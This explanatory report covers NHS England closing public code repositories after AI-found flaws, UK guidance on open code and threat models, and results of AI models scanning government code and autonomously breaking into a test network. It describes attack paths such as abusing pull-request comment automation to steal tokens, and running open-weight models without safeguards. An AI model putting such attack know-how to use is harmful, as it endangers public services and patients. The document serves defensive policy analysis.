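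NHS England said it withdrew public code because public repositories reveal code, design decisions and configuration details, and new AI models can take in and reason about code on a large scale. It gave the example of Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A spokesperson called the restrictions temporary and said NHS England would still publish code where there was a clear need.

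The immediate cause seems to have been a report of actual flaws. According to HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health managers, a non-profit, the Software Stewardship Lab, used its early access to Mythos to find vulnerabilities and told NHS England about them. The non-profit's director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, warned that exploiting the vulnerabilities could seriously affect services the public uses, but said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security".

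It isn't clear whether the flaws were in code that NHS England wrote or in open-source software that others also use. Closing a repository hides a flaw in NHS England's own code from anyone who has no copy. If the flaw is in a shared library, the library stays public, and closing the repository hides only the fact that a particular service uses it. Harbuz said the flaws were "not unique to the NHS", which suggests that at least some were in shared software.

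Mythos may not have been the only reason. In December 2025, months before the order, NHS England removed the open-source policy pages from its websites, which it described as part of a regular clean-up.

### What NHS England withdrew

Nobody seems to have an exact count of the closed repositories. *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from open source* (Eden, 2026) put the number at nearly 200 by mid-May. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) reported estimates from the same week that ran to more than 850.

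The withdrawals continued into the autumn. Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, reported on 23 November that at least 152 repositories from four NHS-related organisations had disappeared since the start of September. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for public bodies to publish their code. The FSFE estimated that these organisations had withdrawn about a third of their repositories since May.

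The repositories included code and documentation for primary care, vaccination and screening services, standards for exchanging data, and programs that produce health statistics. The risk must vary a great deal among them, since a flaw in a live vaccination service could expose patients' records, but one in a script that draws a chart for an annual report probably couldn't. *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026) reports that an archive of repositories that British public bodies had deleted contained mostly web code, data analysis and bits of server software.

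A small part of the health service's code does involve chest imaging, as the pneumothorax detector does. *nhsx mirror*, a public copy of repositories from the NHS technology unit NHSX, includes software for a national database of chest X-rays and CT scans. But that software manages images, and altering a copy of it would not by itself change a diagnosis.

### The government's reply

On 14 May, three days after the deadline, the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the technology ministry published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It didn't name NHS England, but Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, took it as a public rebuke.

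GDS accepted that publishing code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty and speed up analysis". It added that AI may increase this effect, and that the effect matters most where maintenance is weak and fixes are slow. But publishing code doesn't create security flaws, and attackers can find them without the source by probing a running service, feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs or analysing the compiled program.

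GDS therefore told departments to stay open by default. A department that wants to close some code should write a short threat model that states:

- who the attacker is
- what publication adds for that attacker
- the realistic path to harm

Any exception should be narrow and have a time limit, and the department should periodically decide whether to renew it.

Before the test is applied, the guidance requires a public system to have a named owner, a contact for people who find flaws, automatic scanning and agreed deadlines for repairs. Its repository must contain no passwords or sensitive details such as internal network addresses. A department that can't meet these requirements should find the staff or retire the system, and may not close the code instead.

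The last rule, that slow fixes are not a reason to close code, is the most debatable part. If publication helps attackers most where fixes are slow, then slow fixes seem like a good reason to close it. GDS argues that a private repository leaves the flaw in the running service and reduces the pressure to repair it. That is probably right over a year or two. But a hospital can't shut down its appointment system for the six weeks it takes to install a fix, and during those weeks a closed repository might keep some attackers from finding the flaw.

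Other parts of government continued to publish their code. In September, Stevens (2026) described in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source* how the housing ministry had opened the code of a system that manages data about a refugee scheme. The ministry also allows exceptions for security.

### Copies made before the closure

The critics' most practical objection was that NHS England had acted too late, because someone Eden knows had already archived all of NHS England's repositories. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that attackers can still study the live systems. The public, meanwhile, loses an easy way to inspect the code and report problems.

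This objection is strong for the code as it stood in May but weakens with time, because an archive doesn't include code written after the repository closes. If a team has since rewritten half of a booking system, the archive is out of date for that half, although an attacker can still use it to find any old flaws in the other half. Closing a repository therefore gives more protection the longer it stays closed. NHS England described the measure as temporary, but a closure of a few weeks would give almost none of this protection.

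### The best case for NHS England

NHS England had a credible report of serious flaws, and health organisations are often slow to install fixes. One Australian agency took 11 months to upgrade a browser. NHS England also had many repositories and probably too few people to check them all in a week. Making a repository private takes minutes, and a team can make it public again later. Digital Health News quotes Saif Abed, a health cybersecurity adviser, calling the move "a sensible temporary step".

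A later warning supports the concern about old flaws. In November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a once unimaginable scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

All this justifies quickly closing the repositories with reported flaws, and perhaps closing others for a few weeks while staff review them, but it is a poor justification for a blanket rule that was still in force more than six months later. In late November, Näder saw no sign that NHS England had reversed the policy. Abed also expected NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat and a funded plan to address it, but Kimmich and John complained in September that there was no published threat model. Without one, outsiders can't tell which repositories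 were dangerous and which NHS England closed only because the rule covered everything.

There also appears to be no public evidence on whether the closures prevented any attacks. NHS England could investigate this by comparing attempted break-ins at services whose code it closed with those at similar services whose code stayed open.

### What AI found in public code

The fear that AI would find flaws in public code was well founded. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study from June, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine public bodies used advanced AI models to scan their own public repositories. The teams reported 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in AI charges, or about £32 per finding, not counting people's time checking the results.

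One team ran six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the conclusions of the one before, and a person then checked every line. The teams found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407 weaknesses, and they fixed all the critical ones.

An attacker could presumably have run similar scans for a similar price. But openness also helped the defenders, because the code had passed a review before publication and departments could hand it to AI companies with little further checking. They would have had to review closed code first.

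One of the flaws is relevant to tampering. A repository that supported an important government service had old automation that responded to comments on pull requests. A stranger could make it run their own commands by posting a comment in a certain form. They could have used those commands to steal access tokens, then used the tokens to interfere with pull requests, approve automated steps or make an outsider look like a trusted contributor. If the university's repository had this flaw, a stranger who could only read the pneumothorax detector might become able to replace it at its genuine address. Making the government service's repository private would have blocked this attack, because strangers can't comment on a private repository, but so would switching off the old automation.

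In November, the security company ControlPlane published more worrying results. Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, reports that ControlPlane scanned 349 codebases from 33 public bodies and found problems in about 230, or two-thirds. The researcher used Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, which are ordinary commercial models. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a login credential publicly visible for 18 months. The credential still worked and gave access to all of the organisation's SharePoint document sites.

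This partly supports NHS England's decision, since the public would not have seen that credential in a private repository. But employees, contractors and intruders can read private repositories, which is why government rules forbid secrets in any repository, including private ones. Closing the repository also doesn't cancel the credential, so anyone who had already copied it could have kept using it.

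The two-thirds figure also doesn't show that public code is worse than private code, because there is no matching figure for private code. Private code could well contain more secrets, as its programmers don't expect strangers to read it. The government planned to extend its own scans to private code, which might eventually allow a comparison. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) gives a later total from 18 departments.

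### Do the December results change the advice?

When GDS wrote its guidance, the most advanced AI attack that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported was on a small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

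The models had some advantages. The institute had switched off their safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A criminal using the public version would have to get past its safeguards.

That obstacle may not last, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a company's safeguards. Kimmich and John cite the institute's July analysis, which found that the best open-weight models were only four or five months behind the leading closed ones at cyber tasks. If that gap holds, attackers could have models like these, without safeguards, by the spring of 2027. Kimmich and John conclude that closing code because of one model is pointless, since others soon catch up. This doesn't quite follow, because if more attackers have capable models, more of them can search public code, which is a reason to worry about publication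 for longer.

The result is weak evidence about published code in particular, because the institute tested whether models could break into a whole network. GDS would need to know how much faster the same model works with the source code before it could revise the word "modestly".

The answer could go either way, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an attacker needs 50 hours to find a usable flaw in a hospital program without the source and 10 hours with it. If AI makes both searches ten times faster, they take 5 hours and 1 hour. For an attacker with a single target, having the source saved 40 hours before AI and saves 4 hours with it. If the hospital takes two months to repair a flaw, neither saving makes much difference.

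An attacker with many targets, however, gains more from publication when using AI. Before AI, 1,000 hours of searching would have found 20 flaws without the source and 100 with it, or 80 more. With AI, the same 1,000 hours would find 200 flaws without the source and 1,000 with it, or 800 more. The source makes the attacker five times faster in both cases, but with AI its publication leads to ten times as many extra victims. The fivefold speedup might also change, for example if models get better at analysing compiled programs and the source helps less.

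So the December results strengthen the advice to repair flaws quickly and make it less safe to assume that publishing code adds little risk. The threat-model test still works, but departments should apply it again to code for services that outsiders can reach and that take months to patch. The NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It wants them to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

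Attackers' behaviour had changed less by then. In September, attacks had still not risen to match the record number of fixes (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agency blamed cheap open models, resold access to commercial ones and freely available hacking tools (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Making repositories private does little to stop attacks on known weaknesses, which organisations can prevent by installing the fixes they already have.

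### The test applied to the X-ray model

GDS wrote its test for government departments, but the university could use it before publishing the pneumothorax detector. The code would first have to meet the minimum standard, which research code often fails when a grant ends and the person who wrote it leaves. In that case, the university should mark the repository as unmaintained, and any hospital that runs the detector needs its own maintainer.

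Suppose the release includes the program that receives X-rays from the scanner, and that a hospital already runs it. The table gives a short threat model for each danger.

| Question | Flaw-finding | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | A criminal group that scans medical software with AI and wants a ransom | Someone who wants the detector to miss certain patients |
| What does publication add? | A faster search for mistakes in the receiving program | The real weights to start from, and code that looks familiar |
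| What is the path to harm? | The group sends a malformed file to a hospital that hasn't fixed the flaw, then takes over its server | A hospital installs the wrong copy, its checks miss the change, and clinicians act on the false scores |
| Is closing the source justified? | Possibly, for the receiving program until hospitals install a fix | Probably not |

Whether the risk of attackers finding flaws justifies closing the code depends mostly on whether outsiders can reach the program that receives images. If outside clinics can send it images over the internet and the hospital takes months to install fixes, an attacker could realistically cause harm. The university could then reasonably hold back the receiving program while it looks for and fixes flaws. It would have no reason to hold back the model definition or the weights, which don't handle incoming files. If the program accepts images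 only from a scanner on the hospital's internal network, an attacker has to break in some other way first, so the case for closing the code is much weaker.

The university should make this decision before it publishes anything, because NHS England's experience suggests that someone will already have a copy by the time the university tries to withdraw what it published.

Closing the source would do little against altered copies, because the attacker would still have the weights, and a signature check works equally well on public code. If the university had a specific reason to fear this attack, it would have to consider withholding the weights instead.

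The test also doesn't require departments to consider what defenders lose when code is closed. GDS addresses this in general terms by making openness the default. But a department could complete all three parts of the threat model for altered copies, find a plausible path to harm and close the code without considering that outsiders need the original to recognise a fake. Defenders would also lose the reports of flaws that outside readers would have sent in.
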